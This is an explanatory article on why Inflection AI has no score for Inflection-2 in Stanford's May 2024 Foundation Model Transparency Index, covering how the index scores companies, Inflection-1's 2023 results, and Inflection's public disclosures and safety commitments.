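# Inflection AI, Inflection-2 and Stanford's May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index

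## The May 2024 index and Inflection's decision not to take part

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they disclose about the models they build. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) lead it, with colleagues at MIT and Princeton. They use the term "foundation model" for a large model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. The second round of the index, published in May 2024, has no transparency report or score for Inflection-2, a language model that the start-up Inflection AI had announced six months earlier, because Inflection declined to take part.

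Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) contacted the leaders of 19 companies, including Inflection, for the May 2024 index (FMTI v1.1). In a footnote to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, they write that "Cohere and Inflection declined to participate in FMTI v1.1." (Cohere also develops language models.) Fourteen companies submitted reports. Stanford CRFM (2024) lists each of these companies and its model on the page that collects the reports, from Adept's Fuyu-8B to Writer's Palmyra-X, and Inflection is not among them. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the version published in a journal the following year, still reports 14 developers and an average score of 58, so it seems that no late report was added.

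Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the DeepMind laboratory (now part of Google), launched Inflection in 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft appoints Inflection AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* (2024). The company's main product was Pi, a consumer chatbot that emphasized emotional intelligence. The public used Inflection's own language models through Pi. Inflection-1 dates from June 2023, and the company announced Inflection-2 on 22 November 2023. Stanford's researchers gave Inflection-1 a score of 21 out of 100 in October 2023 but never scored Inflection-2.

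### How the index works

The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question worth one point. One, for example, is whether the developer discloses the wages it pays the people who label or write its training data. The researchers sort the indicators into three groups. The 32 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, chiefly data, labor and computing power. Another 33 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and the steps its developer has taken against those risks. The 35 downstream indicators cover release and use, such as the rules for users and the effects on society. The researchers score each developer on a single flagship model.

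Two researchers independently score every indicator for every developer, then discuss their disagreements. Their initial scores matched on 85.2% of 1,000 decisions in October 2023 and 85.3% of 1,400 in May 2024. Each developer can then review and contest its scores before publication.

Developers earn points for disclosing information, so a point is little evidence of how they behave. Bommasani and colleagues describe their bar for awarding points as low. They usually rounded half-points up, and they gave credit to a developer that openly said it would not share a piece of information. But they strictly required disclosures to be explicit, so a company that considered it obvious who owned its training hardware earned no credit for this until it named the owner.

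### From searching to asking

For the first round, in October 2023, the researchers scored ten developers on public documents they found by searching the internet, so no company could avoid a score by staying silent. Inflection-1 received its 21 points this way.

For the May 2024 index, the researchers kept the same 100 indicators and standards but asked each developer to write a transparency report addressing every indicator. They did so because searching for the information takes a lot of work and can miss things, and documents that address an indicator only indirectly are hard to score consistently. A search can also find only what is already public, whereas a company writing a report may decide to publish something new.

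The drawback was that a company could now opt out. Companies did not have to answer, and the researchers did not search for information about those that refused. Five of the 19 companies they approached therefore have no score for May 2024: 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI. Of these, only Cohere and Inflection had been in the first round.

The new method also relied more on the developer's own judgment in other ways. If a company did not claim an indicator, the researchers scored it zero, although in the first round they had several times found qualifying material in companies' documents that the companies themselves did not think qualified. Companies also chose their own flagship model, under guidance to consider the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its effect on society. Three of the eight returning developers submitted the same model the researchers had scored in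 October. So if Inflection had taken part, it might have submitted Inflection-1, though the guidance would have favored the newer, larger model.

The 14 developers that filed averaged 57.93 points, with a median of 57. StarCoder, a code-writing model from BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, scored highest with 85, and Adept scored lowest with 33. Stanford CRFM (2024) notes that the top score had risen by 31 points since October and the bottom score by 21.

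Developers disclosed least on the upstream indicators, where they earned 46% of the available points, compared with 61% on the model indicators and 65% on the downstream ones. Upstream scores also varied most, with StarCoder's developers earning all 32 points and Adept earning one. Disclosure about computing power rose from 17% of available points to 51%. Outside access to training data fell from 20% to 7%, which Bommasani and colleagues attributed to the legal risk of revealing copyrighted, private or illegal material.

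Much of the overall improvement came from the reporting itself. All 14 developers disclosed something new, on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, using 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Without the new disclosures, the average would have been nearer 44, perhaps the best available estimate of what another round of searching would have produced.

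### The timing of the refusal

The researchers wrote to company leaders between December 2023 and January 2024. The participating developers filed their reports in February, the researchers scored them in March, and the developers responded in April. According to SiliconANGLE's *Stanford HAI says generative AI model transparency is improving* (2024), the results came out on 21 May.

Inflection announced Inflection-2 on 22 November, shortly before the first requests went out, so it cannot have refused to take part for lack of a new model to report on.

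On 19 March 2024, about two months before the May 2024 index, Microsoft made Suleyman head of its consumer AI business and hired most of Inflection's staff, as Bass (2024) reported that day in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder*. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later reviewed the arrangement as a merger and allowed it. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including a second co-founder, Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also took a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property. Inflection continued under a new chief executive, with a different business model.

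Inflection may have refused because it was about to lose its staff, which would have left it little reason to spend weeks on a voluntary report, but the dates don't establish this. Bommasani and colleagues give neither a reason nor a date for the refusal. The reports were due in February and Microsoft's announcement came more than two weeks into March, so the departures themselves can hardly explain why Inflection filed nothing. Negotiations over the departures might explain it, if they had begun by the time the reports were due. Bass doesn't say when they began, and neither does the CMA in the summary of its decision.

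It seems safe to infer that even if Inflection had filed in February, someone there would still have had to argue over scores and approve the final text in April, after Microsoft had hired nearly the whole team.

Inflection seems never to have explained its decision in public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which covers the following round, reports reasons other companies gave for not taking part. One said that it did not see itself as an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that focus on enterprise customers, and a third that its team was too busy. The first two would have been odd reasons for Inflection to give, since it trained its own models and offered a consumer chatbot. The third could have applied to Inflection, as it could to almost any AI start-up that winter.

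A lack of pressure from customers may also have contributed to Inflection's decision. Some of the developers that took part in May 2024 told the researchers they did so because customers had asked how transparent their products were. Inflection had few customers in a position to ask. The CMA found that its plans to supply models to businesses were still at an early stage. This explanation is a guess about incentives and doesn't show what Inflection's leaders thought.

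### What the refusals did to the average

The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, but the two averages cover different groups of companies. Inflection and Cohere, which were both missing from the May round, had scored 21 and 34 in October, below that round's average. Fortune (2023) reported most of the other October scores, including 53 for Hugging Face, 48 for OpenAI and 12 for Amazon.

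| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All ten developers, October 2023 | 37.0 |
| The eight that returned, October 2023 | 39.4 |
| The same eight, May 2024 | 58.3 |
| All 14 developers, May 2024 | 57.9 |
| The 14, plus Inflection and Cohere at their old scores | 54.1 |
| The 14, plus Inflection and Cohere, each 19 points higher than before | 56.5 |

The eight developers with scores in both rounds gained 19 points on average, which is a better measure of how much companies changed than the 21-point rise in the overall average. The two figures differ because the group of developers changed. Leaving out Inflection and Cohere raises the October average by 2.4 points, from 37 to 39.4. The six newcomers averaged 57.5 and lowered the May average from 58.3 to 57.9, which offset about 0.3 of a point of that increase.

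The last two rows of the table use hypothetical scores for Inflection and Cohere. If both had returned with unchanged scores, the average would have been about 54 and the rise 17 points. That assumption is probably too harsh, because all eight returning developers improved. If Inflection and Cohere had each gained the typical 19 points, the average would have been 56.5. On these assumptions, their refusals raised the May average by between one and four points, so most of the improvement would remain if they had taken part.

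The group of eight also changed slightly between the two indexes. Hugging Face appeared in October with the research collaboration BigScience and its model BLOOMZ, and in May with different partners and StarCoder. The other seven gained an average of 17 points.

None of this gives a usable estimate of what Inflection-2 would have scored, because individual developers' gains ranged from one point to 50. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, scored 25 in October, four points above Inflection, and 75 in the second round with the same model, Jurassic-2. For the second round it published its first model card (a standard summary of what a model is and how it performs) and an estimate of the carbon emissions from training. New disclosures account for roughly half of its 75 points, which is less than the 50 points it gained, so some of the gain presumably came from facts that were already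 public but that the researchers had missed or judged too vague in October.

OpenAI also entered the same model twice, GPT-4, and gained a single point. Its only change was to clarify that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-generated content because the tool was inaccurate. AI21 gained 50 points answering the same questions, also about an unchanged model, so the difference mostly reflects how much each company was willing to disclose. Inflection could have ended up near either of them if it had taken part.

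Inflection's release strategy would not have narrowed the range of its likely scores much. The company did not release its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In May 2024, the median developer that kept its weights private scored 5.5 points below the median developer that released them, but individual scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

### The December 2025 index

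Most companies declined to take part in the third round, which Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for human-centered AI, announced on 9 December 2025. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that participation fell from 74% to 30%.

In December 2025, declining to file a report no longer always meant going without a score. The researchers wrote reports themselves for six companies that had filed none: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They searched public documents, as in October 2023, and ran an AI agent in parallel to find material they had overlooked. xAI, which had no score in May 2024, received 14 points, level with Midjourney at the bottom of the table.

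The average score fell from 58 to 41, but the two figures are hard to compare because the team had rewritten the indicators and made several of them stricter. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those that did not, and they attribute much of the difference to the effort companies put in.

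Inflection is not among the 13 companies whose reports Stanford CRFM (2025) lists for that round, and it is unclear whether the researchers contacted it. Wan and colleagues say that ten of the companies they contacted received no score, but they name only nine. Those nine include Cohere, which declined again, but not Inflection. They also excluded developers that had not released a foundation model in 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so Inflection's only score in the index is still the 21 points for Inflection-1.

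## How Inflection-1 scored in October 2023

Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (October 2023) gave Inflection-1 a score of 21 points, which put Inflection ninth of the ten developers, just behind AI21 Labs and ahead of Amazon. The index counted only what companies had made public by 15 September 2023. Amazon's model, Titan Text, was still in a private preview, Fortune noted that October. Inflection therefore had the lowest score of any developer whose model the public could already use, though people could use Inflection-1 only through Pi.

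| Developer | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (highest) | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| Average of ten | 7.2 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 37 |
| AI21 Labs | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Inflection | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Amazon | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Inflection scored 16 points below the average. It lost about seven of those points on the upstream indicators and another seven on the model indicators, but fewer than two on the downstream ones.

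One table in Stanford CRFM's paper on this round has 20% at the foot of Inflection's column, which is easy to mistake for its score. The figure is the average of Inflection's percentages on 13 of the 23 topics that the indicators cover. AI21 Labs, which scored four points more, also has 20% there, and the 13 topics leave out a third of the points Inflection earned. The researchers also describe a 30-point range between Meta and Inflection, but the two scored 54 and 21, a gap of 33.

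### What Inflection left out

Inflection scored zero on the upstream indicators, as did AI21 Labs and Amazon. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, reports the same zeros. At least one competitor earned the point on 26 of the 32 upstream indicators, some of which require very little disclosure. Five of the ten developers got a point for naming the owner of their training hardware, and six got one for describing the stages of training.

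Inflection's seven points on the model indicators were for:

- stating what kind of input the model takes
- stating what kind of output it produces
- putting key information about the model in one central document
- describing its capabilities
- evaluating its capabilities
- describing its limitations
- describing mitigations, the steps taken to reduce its risks

At least six of the ten developers earned each of these points, and all ten earned the two for input and output.

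Inflection scored zero on all seven risk indicators. These cover whether a developer describes its model's risks, demonstrates them with examples and measures them, both for unintended harms such as bias and for deliberate misuse such as fraud. Hugging Face and Amazon also scored zero, and developers earned only 24% of the points on average.

Inflection was the only developer that gave outsiders no "black-box" access, meaning a way to send the model inputs and receive its outputs. Anyone could talk to Pi, but the researchers evidently did not count this as access to Inflection-1. A likely reason is that the two were not the same model. Inflection AI's technical memo *Inflection-1* (2023) explains that the company adapted the model before using it in Pi, which enhanced some of its capabilities and suppressed others. The researchers did treat Pi as Inflection's distribution channel when they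 scored the downstream indicators.

Inflection probably lost more than one point because of the lack of access. It was also the only developer to miss the point for third-party evaluation of limitations, which the researchers award if outsiders could evaluate a model's limitations, even if nobody has. AI21 Labs, which did offer access, earned five points for third-party evaluations and for tests of trustworthiness on the public benchmark HELM. Inflection earned none of those five points, and its total was only four points lower.

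### Where Inflection did better than most

Inflection did comparatively well on usage policy and model behavior policy. It earned three of five points on usage policy, the same as Google and Anthropic, and only OpenAI earned more, with four. On model behavior policy, which covers what the model may and may not do, it earned two of three points, tying OpenAI and Anthropic for the highest score. The average developer earned 23% of the points on that topic.

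Only Inflection and OpenAI disclosed a way for users to appeal when the company decides they have broken its rules. Only Inflection and Stability AI gave information about how they might enforce limits on their models' behavior. Only Inflection and Google earned the point for disclosing whether users receive a reason when the company acts against them. A company that openly said it gives no reasons would also have earned that point, so the point alone does not show that Inflection explained its decisions to users.

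In this area, Inflection did not earn the point for explaining how it detects and acts on violations of its usage policy. The researchers required it to disclose most of the procedure, and a line reserving the right to close accounts was not enough. Inflection also did not earn the point for explaining how its two policies fit together, for example what the model does when a user asks for help with something the usage policy prohibits.

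Most of Inflection's other downstream points were ones that many developers earned. It published terms of service and a data protection policy, as all ten developers did, and it told users of Pi's web version that they were talking to an AI system. The researchers noted that Inflection's mobile app did not appear to meet the same standard, but they did not score mobile apps. Inflection was also one of five developers to disclose some way of monitoring how people use its model.

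Inflection scored zero on model updates, which covers version numbers, change logs and notice of when a model will be retired. The researchers suggest this may be partly because Inflection-1 was at an earlier stage of release than some of the other models. Inflection also scored zero on documentation for people building on Inflection-1, which is unsurprising because the company gave outsiders no direct access to the model.

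### The Inflection-1 memo

Inflection's memo, dated 22 June 2023, earned some points and missed others. The published tables list scores without reasons, so the connections below between the memo and particular scores are inferences from the indicators' definitions.

Most of the memo's seven pages report results on standard tests. On MMLU, a collection of 57 sets of exam questions, Inflection-1 scored 72.7%, compared with 70.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. It also beat GPT-3.5 on school mathematics problems, 62.9% to 57.1%, but did worse on a coding test, 35.4% to 48.1%. Inflection presumably earned the point for evaluating capabilities because of these results, and the memo would qualify as the central document. It contains no examples of the model's output that a general reader could judge, which fits the zero for demonstrating capabilities.

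Inflection's zero for reproducibility is hard to explain. The researchers assume that outsiders can reproduce results on standard benchmarks, and Inflection used many such benchmarks and usually described how it ran them. The other five developers that earned the evaluation point also earned the reproducibility point. The zero could be a mistake, or the researchers may have found some detail of the tests missing.

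The memo is much less specific about how Inflection built the model. Inflection writes that it used "thousands" of Nvidia H100 chips. The hardware indicator requires the type of chip and the number to one significant figure, so "thousands" did not meet it, though "3,000" would have. The researchers acknowledge that yes-or-no scoring has a weakness, because a company that discloses too little gets the same zero as one that discloses nothing.

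Inflection also said that it trained Inflection-1 with no more FLOP than Google used for PaLM 540B, which it put at roughly ten times the FLOP used for GPT-3. This upper limit gives a rough idea of scale but not the model's actual training compute. No developer earned the compute point in October 2023, although several had published enough for outsiders to estimate a total or an upper bound.

Inflection openly declined to answer the remaining questions, saying that the architecture, dataset and training procedure were proprietary and that it was leaving out the details. The researchers gave credit for open refusals, but it seems that a general refusal was not enough and that a company had to address the particular indicator. OpenAI had made a similar general statement about GPT-4 and also scored zero for architecture, model size and training compute.

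The memo has little on safety. Inflection says it adds safety measures when it adapts the model for Pi, and promises to describe them in a separate memo. It therefore probably earned the point for describing mitigations at least partly through other documents. The same may be true of the point for limitations, since the only weakness Inflection discusses in the memo is in writing code.

### Inflection's challenge to its scores

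Companies had two business weeks to respond to their draft scores, and all ten did. Inflection was one of eight that contested particular scores, which they could do only with information that had been public by the September cut-off. The researchers name Mustafa Suleyman and Tim Hwang as the people at Inflection who engaged with them.

The eight companies contested an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points, or about one point for every seven challenges. The researchers promised to keep the correspondence private and did not publish each company's gain, so it is unknown which scores Inflection disputed or whether its challenges added any of its 21 points. If it gained the average amount, it started at about 20.

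More is public about the researchers' side. In *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, AI Snake Oil's post announcing the results, the researchers write that their online repository holds a justification for every score. The repository's introductory page, Stanford HAI's *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, now describes the May 2024 materials. The October 2023 justifications are the place to check the inferences above, especially the one about reproducibility.

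### Whether the index favors companies that sell a service

The index came out on 18 October 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Eight days later, Lambert and three co-authors published a long criticism, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), which also appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. The four acknowledge that they had a stake in the results, because they had worked on BLOOMZ, the model scored under Hugging Face's name, or belonged to institutions that had.

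EleutherAI's main objection is that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product rather than how open it is about a model. Many of the questions make sense only for a company that runs a service, such as whether banned users can appeal or whether users know that they are talking to an AI system. A research group that releases a model for anyone to download has no accounts to close and often cannot tell who uses its work. EleutherAI counts more than ten questions that cannot apply to BLOOMZ, but only three points out of 100 for releasing the model's weights and training data, which many researchers would consider the core of transparency.

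In correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, the index's researchers replied that releasing weights helps a developer on six indicators, three about access to the model and three about updates to it. EleutherAI answered that GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, had earned five of the six. Inflection earned none of them, so its score doesn't support the idea that a closed model gets these points easily.

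Inflection otherwise fits the criticism well. Two thirds of its points came from downstream indicators, the largest share of any developer, compared with about 42% across all ten. It scored best on the kind of question that EleutherAI considers specific to services.

The 13 indicators on usage policy, model behavior policy, user interfaces and user data made Inflection look more transparent relative to other developers. In a rough test that removes them, Inflection loses nine of its 21 points and scores 12 out of the remaining 87, or 14%, while the average developer loses 6.6 points and scores 35%. Inflection still ranks ninth, but only three points ahead of Amazon instead of nine.

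Although Inflection ran a service, it scored 14 on the downstream indicators, below Meta (18), Hugging Face (16) and Stability AI (18), the three companies that had released weights. As a group, those three also outscored the seven closed developers in every part of the index, and Stanford CRFM found the same pattern in the December 2025 round. This does not refute the criticism. EleutherAI argues that open developers came out ahead despite the bias, so the true gap must be wider. The calculation above is consistent with that view, since Hugging Face would lose only five of its 53 points.

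EleutherAI also describes the index as mostly a "pay-to-win game", because large companies, unlike small ones, can hire people to write a document for each indicator. The researchers partly concede this in their discussion of limitations, where they accept that a developer could raise its score without becoming more transparent, for instance by stating that it does not share certain information and giving a reason. But a shortage of staff can explain little of Inflection's result. The company was already writing a memo and chose to leave out the number of chips, the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, each of which would have taken one line.

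## What Inflection published and withheld about Inflection-2

Stanford's researchers never scored what Inflection published about Inflection-2, so any comparison with the indicators is an informal reading of company documents. The indicators did not change between October 2023 and May 2024, so the October definitions are a fair guide to what a report would have needed to include.

Inflection published little about Inflection-2. It released a blog post, *Inflection-2* (2023), on 22 November. About three weeks earlier, it had published a statement of its general safety practices, *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), which does not mention the model. Inflection seems not to have written a technical memo like the one for Inflection-1.

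### Computing power

Inflection was most open about computing power. It announced that it had trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using about 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips worked in "fp8 mixed precision", meaning they did part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster but less exact. These figures were clearly more specific than those in the Inflection-1 memo.

Stanford CRFM defines seven indicators on computing power. The last column below is an informal judgment.

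| Indicator | What earns the point | What Inflection published | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute hardware | Type and number of chips used for this model | 5,000 Nvidia H100s | Plausibly met |
| Compute usage | Total FLOP to one significant figure, and what the total covers | About 10²⁵ FLOP | Doubtful |
| Hardware owner | Who owns the chips | "Our" cluster, with thanks to three partners | Doubtful |
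| Development duration | Weeks, days or hours, to one significant figure | Nothing | Missed |
| Energy usage | Energy used, to one significant figure | Nothing | Missed |
| Carbon emissions | Emissions, to one significant figure | Nothing | Missed |
| Broader environmental impact | A meaningful discussion, for example of cooling water | Nothing | Missed |

Inflection's hardware disclosure seems to be enough to earn the point, since its wording has the same form as Stanford CRFM's example of a sufficient answer, "800 NVIDIA H100 GPUs".

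The FLOP figure is harder to judge. "About 10²⁵" could mean 1 × 10²⁵, which has the required one significant figure, or an order of magnitude, which would also cover 2 × 10²⁵. The researchers also wanted to know whether a total covers a single training run or includes other work, such as failed runs and the training of helper models, but Inflection didn't specify. Its total can't include aligning the model (training it to be helpful and safe), because that had not yet happened.

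Inflection wrote of "our 22,000 GPU cluster" and thanked Nvidia, Microsoft and CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, for helping to build it. A company can call a cluster its own whether it bought the chips or rents them. The researchers insisted on explicit statements about ownership, so they might well have denied Inflection the point for ownership.

Readers can roughly estimate the missing duration by assuming that each chip averaged between 400 and 800 trillion operations a second, a range that does not come from Inflection. At that rate, the run would have taken between four and eight weeks. The index gives no credit for facts that readers have to work out.

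### Data and the model itself

In the announcement, Inflection disclosed nothing about the training dataset's size, sources or licenses, or about who labeled or wrote any of it. In its frontier safety policy, the company wrote that it trains its models "primarily on the same publicly available datasets" that other companies and academic researchers use. Its legal team and chief executive reviewed all training data and decided whether and on what terms to use it.

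This probably earns Inflection very few points. One indicator covers how a developer chooses its data sources, and a partial answer is enough to meet it, but Inflection explained who chooses and said hardly anything about how. Calling data "publicly available" also doesn't establish its copyright or licensing status, which other indicators cover, because much of the text that anyone can read online is under copyright.

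Trade secrecy doesn't fully explain these gaps. Stanford CRFM would have given a developer a point for reporting that it didn't filter harmful data, and another for reporting that it took no steps to remove personal information. The same applied to adding synthetic data and to protections for data workers. Inflection could have described its practice in each area in a sentence, whatever that practice was, without helping a competitor much.

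The acknowledgments might have earned one further upstream point, for naming the third parties involved in developing the model. But that indicator covers partners at any stage, and Inflection thanked the three companies only for their work on the cluster, so a reader can't tell whether others supplied data or labor.

Inflection has since become somewhat more forthcoming about data. In a notice dated December 2025, Inflection AI lists public web pages, licensed datasets, synthetic data and information from its users as sources. It also says that an outside company flags web addresses with inappropriate or sensitive content, and that before training it excludes content flagged as sensitive. The notice covers the company's models in general and came two years after Inflection-2, so it is weak evidence about what went into that model.

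Inflection wrote that Inflection-2 was "multiple times larger" than Inflection-1. The index's model size indicator requires the number of parameters, or weights, to one significant figure. Inflection had never published that number for Inflection-1, so readers could not calculate Inflection-2's size from the comparison. Inflection did not describe the model's architecture either.

Inflection published test results for Inflection-2 in November 2023. It claimed that the model was then the second most capable in the world, after GPT-4, and that it beat Google's PaLM 2 Large on most standard tests. Inflection placed the Google model in the same class of training compute as its own. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it reported 89.0 for Inflection-2 and 95.3 for GPT-4, but warned that the two results were not directly comparable. Inflection also reported how many examples it gave the model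 in each test and mostly kept to the format of the Inflection-1 memo, so it would presumably have kept the index's point for evaluating capabilities.

### Safety practices without safety results

Inflection wrote the frontier safety policy because the British government had asked leading companies, before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, to set out their policies in nine areas, from model evaluations to the security of model weights. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) links to seven responses, including Inflection's.

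According to Inflection, an in-house safety team, independent of the product and technical teams, reviewed each model before launch and could delay a release or scrap a feature. Outside experts helped with red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They included mental health professionals, who helped check how the models handled sensitive conversations. A separate effort examined whether the models posed a biosecurity risk. After launch, the safety team monitored use around the clock, with "tripwire" systems that alerted staff to unusual behavior. The company also said it was running a closed pilot of a bug bounty, which invited security researchers to look for flaws in the model as well as in ordinary software.

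Inflection published no results from any of this. It wrote that a model that failed its internal standards could not launch, but it did not publish the standards or say whether a model had ever failed. It mentioned the biosecurity work but reported no findings. It also wrote that it could not safely disclose all its security measures, which is reasonable for protections against theft but would not justify withholding, say, the rate at which Pi produced hateful content in testing.

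In its announcement of Inflection-2, Inflection wrote that its safety team ensures that models are "rigorously evaluated", but it reported only capability results. Those results are for the model as it stood after its initial training, a version that Inflection did not intend to release to the public. Inflection planned to put the model through "a series of alignment steps", which it did not describe, before using it in Pi.

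Inflection could probably have kept the index point it already had for describing its mitigations. It would not have earned points for showing that they work, although in October 2023 no developer provided a reproducible or third-party assessment of its mitigations. Inflection was more clearly weak on risks, where Inflection-1 had scored no points and Inflection published no new measurements with Inflection-2.

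Matthew Gray, who reviewed other companies' responses to the British government, raised a different concern in a forum comment. He thought Inflection said the right things about red-teaming and security but did not address the risks of its own product. A companion that understands psychology well enough to help people change could also manipulate them, and Gray found no research in the policy on that danger. Inflection partly addressed this concern, but only with a plan. It wrote that it was building a team to study personal AI, drawing on psychology and sociology, and that it would release research as 2024 began.

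### Usage policies

No copy of Pi's terms or safety page from between November 2023 and May 2024 seems to be readily available, so the best evidence comes from researchers who read the terms at the time. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the rules of 30 developers in a table last updated on 18 April 2024. Inflection kept its rules in an "Acceptable Use" section of its terms of service and applied them to all its services, with no separate rules for any particular model. Twelve other developers in the table, including Midjourney and Perplexity, relied on general terms of service in the same way.

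In an earlier post with the same title, Klyman gives Inflection as an example of a company that banned misinformation outright, while some other developers prohibited only verifiable falsehoods that users spread to cause harm. The March 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* lists Inflection, OpenAI and Midjourney as the companies that let users appeal enforcement. It also says that Inflection had no access program for researchers and did not promise legal protection to people who test its models for flaws outside ordinary security research.

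Inflection would therefore probably have scored about as well on usage policy in May 2024 as it had with Inflection-1. Its appeals process, for example, was still in place.

Inflection AI's current rules are a poor guide to its old ones. Its *Terms of Service*, updated in December 2025, still prohibit misinformation and hateful or sexually explicit content. They also prohibit social scoring and inferring people's emotions at work. These two prohibitions look like later additions because they resemble those in the EU's AI Act. Inflection AI's *Transparency & Content Moderation Policy*, also from December 2025, describes how automated systems and human reviewers find violations and what penalties follow. Inflection-1 did not receive the point for explaining enforcement, and a document like this might have earned it two years earlier.

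### The promised safety paper and model documentation

Inflection said more than once that it would publish a paper on safety. Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023), posted on 21 July, mentions "a forthcoming paper exploring the safety of our systems". In its frontier safety policy that October, the company called a technical safety paper its "next milestone". It also supported model cards and wrote that it was setting up a process to release each new model with "applicable safety documentation".

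Inflection seems to have published neither the paper nor a model card for Inflection-2. However, it had promised to document the models it released, and in November it had finished training Inflection-2 but had not yet released it. It wrote that the model would "soon" power Pi, so it could still have published the documentation at launch.

On 7 March 2024, Inflection put Inflection-2's successor into Pi for all users. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) contains detailed results on mathematics, coding and science, but no safety results. Inflection wrote only one thing about safety, that the model kept Pi's "extraordinary safety standards". The company had clearly put work into documenting its capability tests. It found that nearly a quarter of the examples in three categories of MT-Bench, a popular test, had wrong reference answers or flawed questions, and it published a corrected version.

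Inflection disclosed less about the training compute for Inflection-2.5 than for Inflection-2. It gave no chip count or FLOP total, saying only that training had taken 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders could not convert the percentage into a FLOP figure. Inflection did report that Pi had one million daily and six million monthly users. Stanford CRFM had found in October that no developer disclosed much about its model's effect on the world, including how many people used it.

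Inflection compared Inflection-2.5 with Inflection-1 and GPT-4, and did not say whether Inflection-2 had ever run Pi. The public may have had access to Inflection-2 for a few weeks that winter, or never. Either way, a report on Inflection-2 filed in February would have been out of date by the time the index appeared in May. Klyman's table from April already lists Inflection-2.5 as the company's flagship model.

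Inflection had also planned to open its bug bounty more widely before the end of 2023, but there is no sign that it did. Researchers who looked for evidence up to the end of 2024 cite only the closed pilot.

### The White House commitments

Those researchers were testing a separate set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that Inflection and six larger companies made to the White House in July 2023. Inflection later wrote that it had been the first to sign up. One commitment was to report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The reports were to include safety evaluations, a discussion of societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming).

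It isn't clear that Inflection-2 fell under this commitment. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. Inflection itself ranked Inflection-2 behind GPT-4. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Inflection-2 would have met that test, but Inflection had signed the earlier text. Still, when Inflection announced the model, it cited the commitments as evidence that it took safety seriously, so it is fair to ask whether it acted on them.

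Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on what they had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the four authors, Bommasani and Klyman, also lead the transparency index. Inflection earned 11 of the 30 points, or 37%, compared with an average of 53%. The other six July signatories all scored at least 67%. Four of Inflection's 11 points were for marking AI-generated audio and images, and it received them automatically because its main models produce neither.

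On public reporting, Inflection scored three out of seven, for capabilities, limitations and prohibited uses. The researchers found no safety evaluations, no report on societal risks and no results of adversarial testing. This score is the most informative part of the study for Inflection because public reporting was the only commitment that required companies to publish anything. A zero elsewhere may mean only that a company kept its work private. The study scores the company up to the end of 2024, not Inflection-2 specifically, and credits it for describing the capabilities of a later version, Pi 3.0. But the search went back to the start of 2023, so the study also supports the conclusion that the promised safety paper never came out.

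Some of the scores look debatable. Inflection received nothing for external red-teaming because, according to the scorers, it mentioned outside experts but gave no further information. Its frontier safety policy did give a little more, describing the work with mental health professionals and on biosecurity. Another score may have been too generous. Only Inflection and Google earned the point for empowering their safety teams, and Inflection earned it based on its own description. Two scorers working separately agreed on about 76% of their initial decisions, a lower rate than in the index, and the researchers partly blame the vague wording of the commitments.

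Wang and colleagues also mention an earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which asked the seven original companies for the first anniversary of the commitments what they had done to meet them. Inflection was the only one that did not reply. Microsoft had hired most of its staff by then.

### The Seoul commitments

After those departures, Inflection and 15 other companies also agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the same month as the index. Each company promised to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks from its models.

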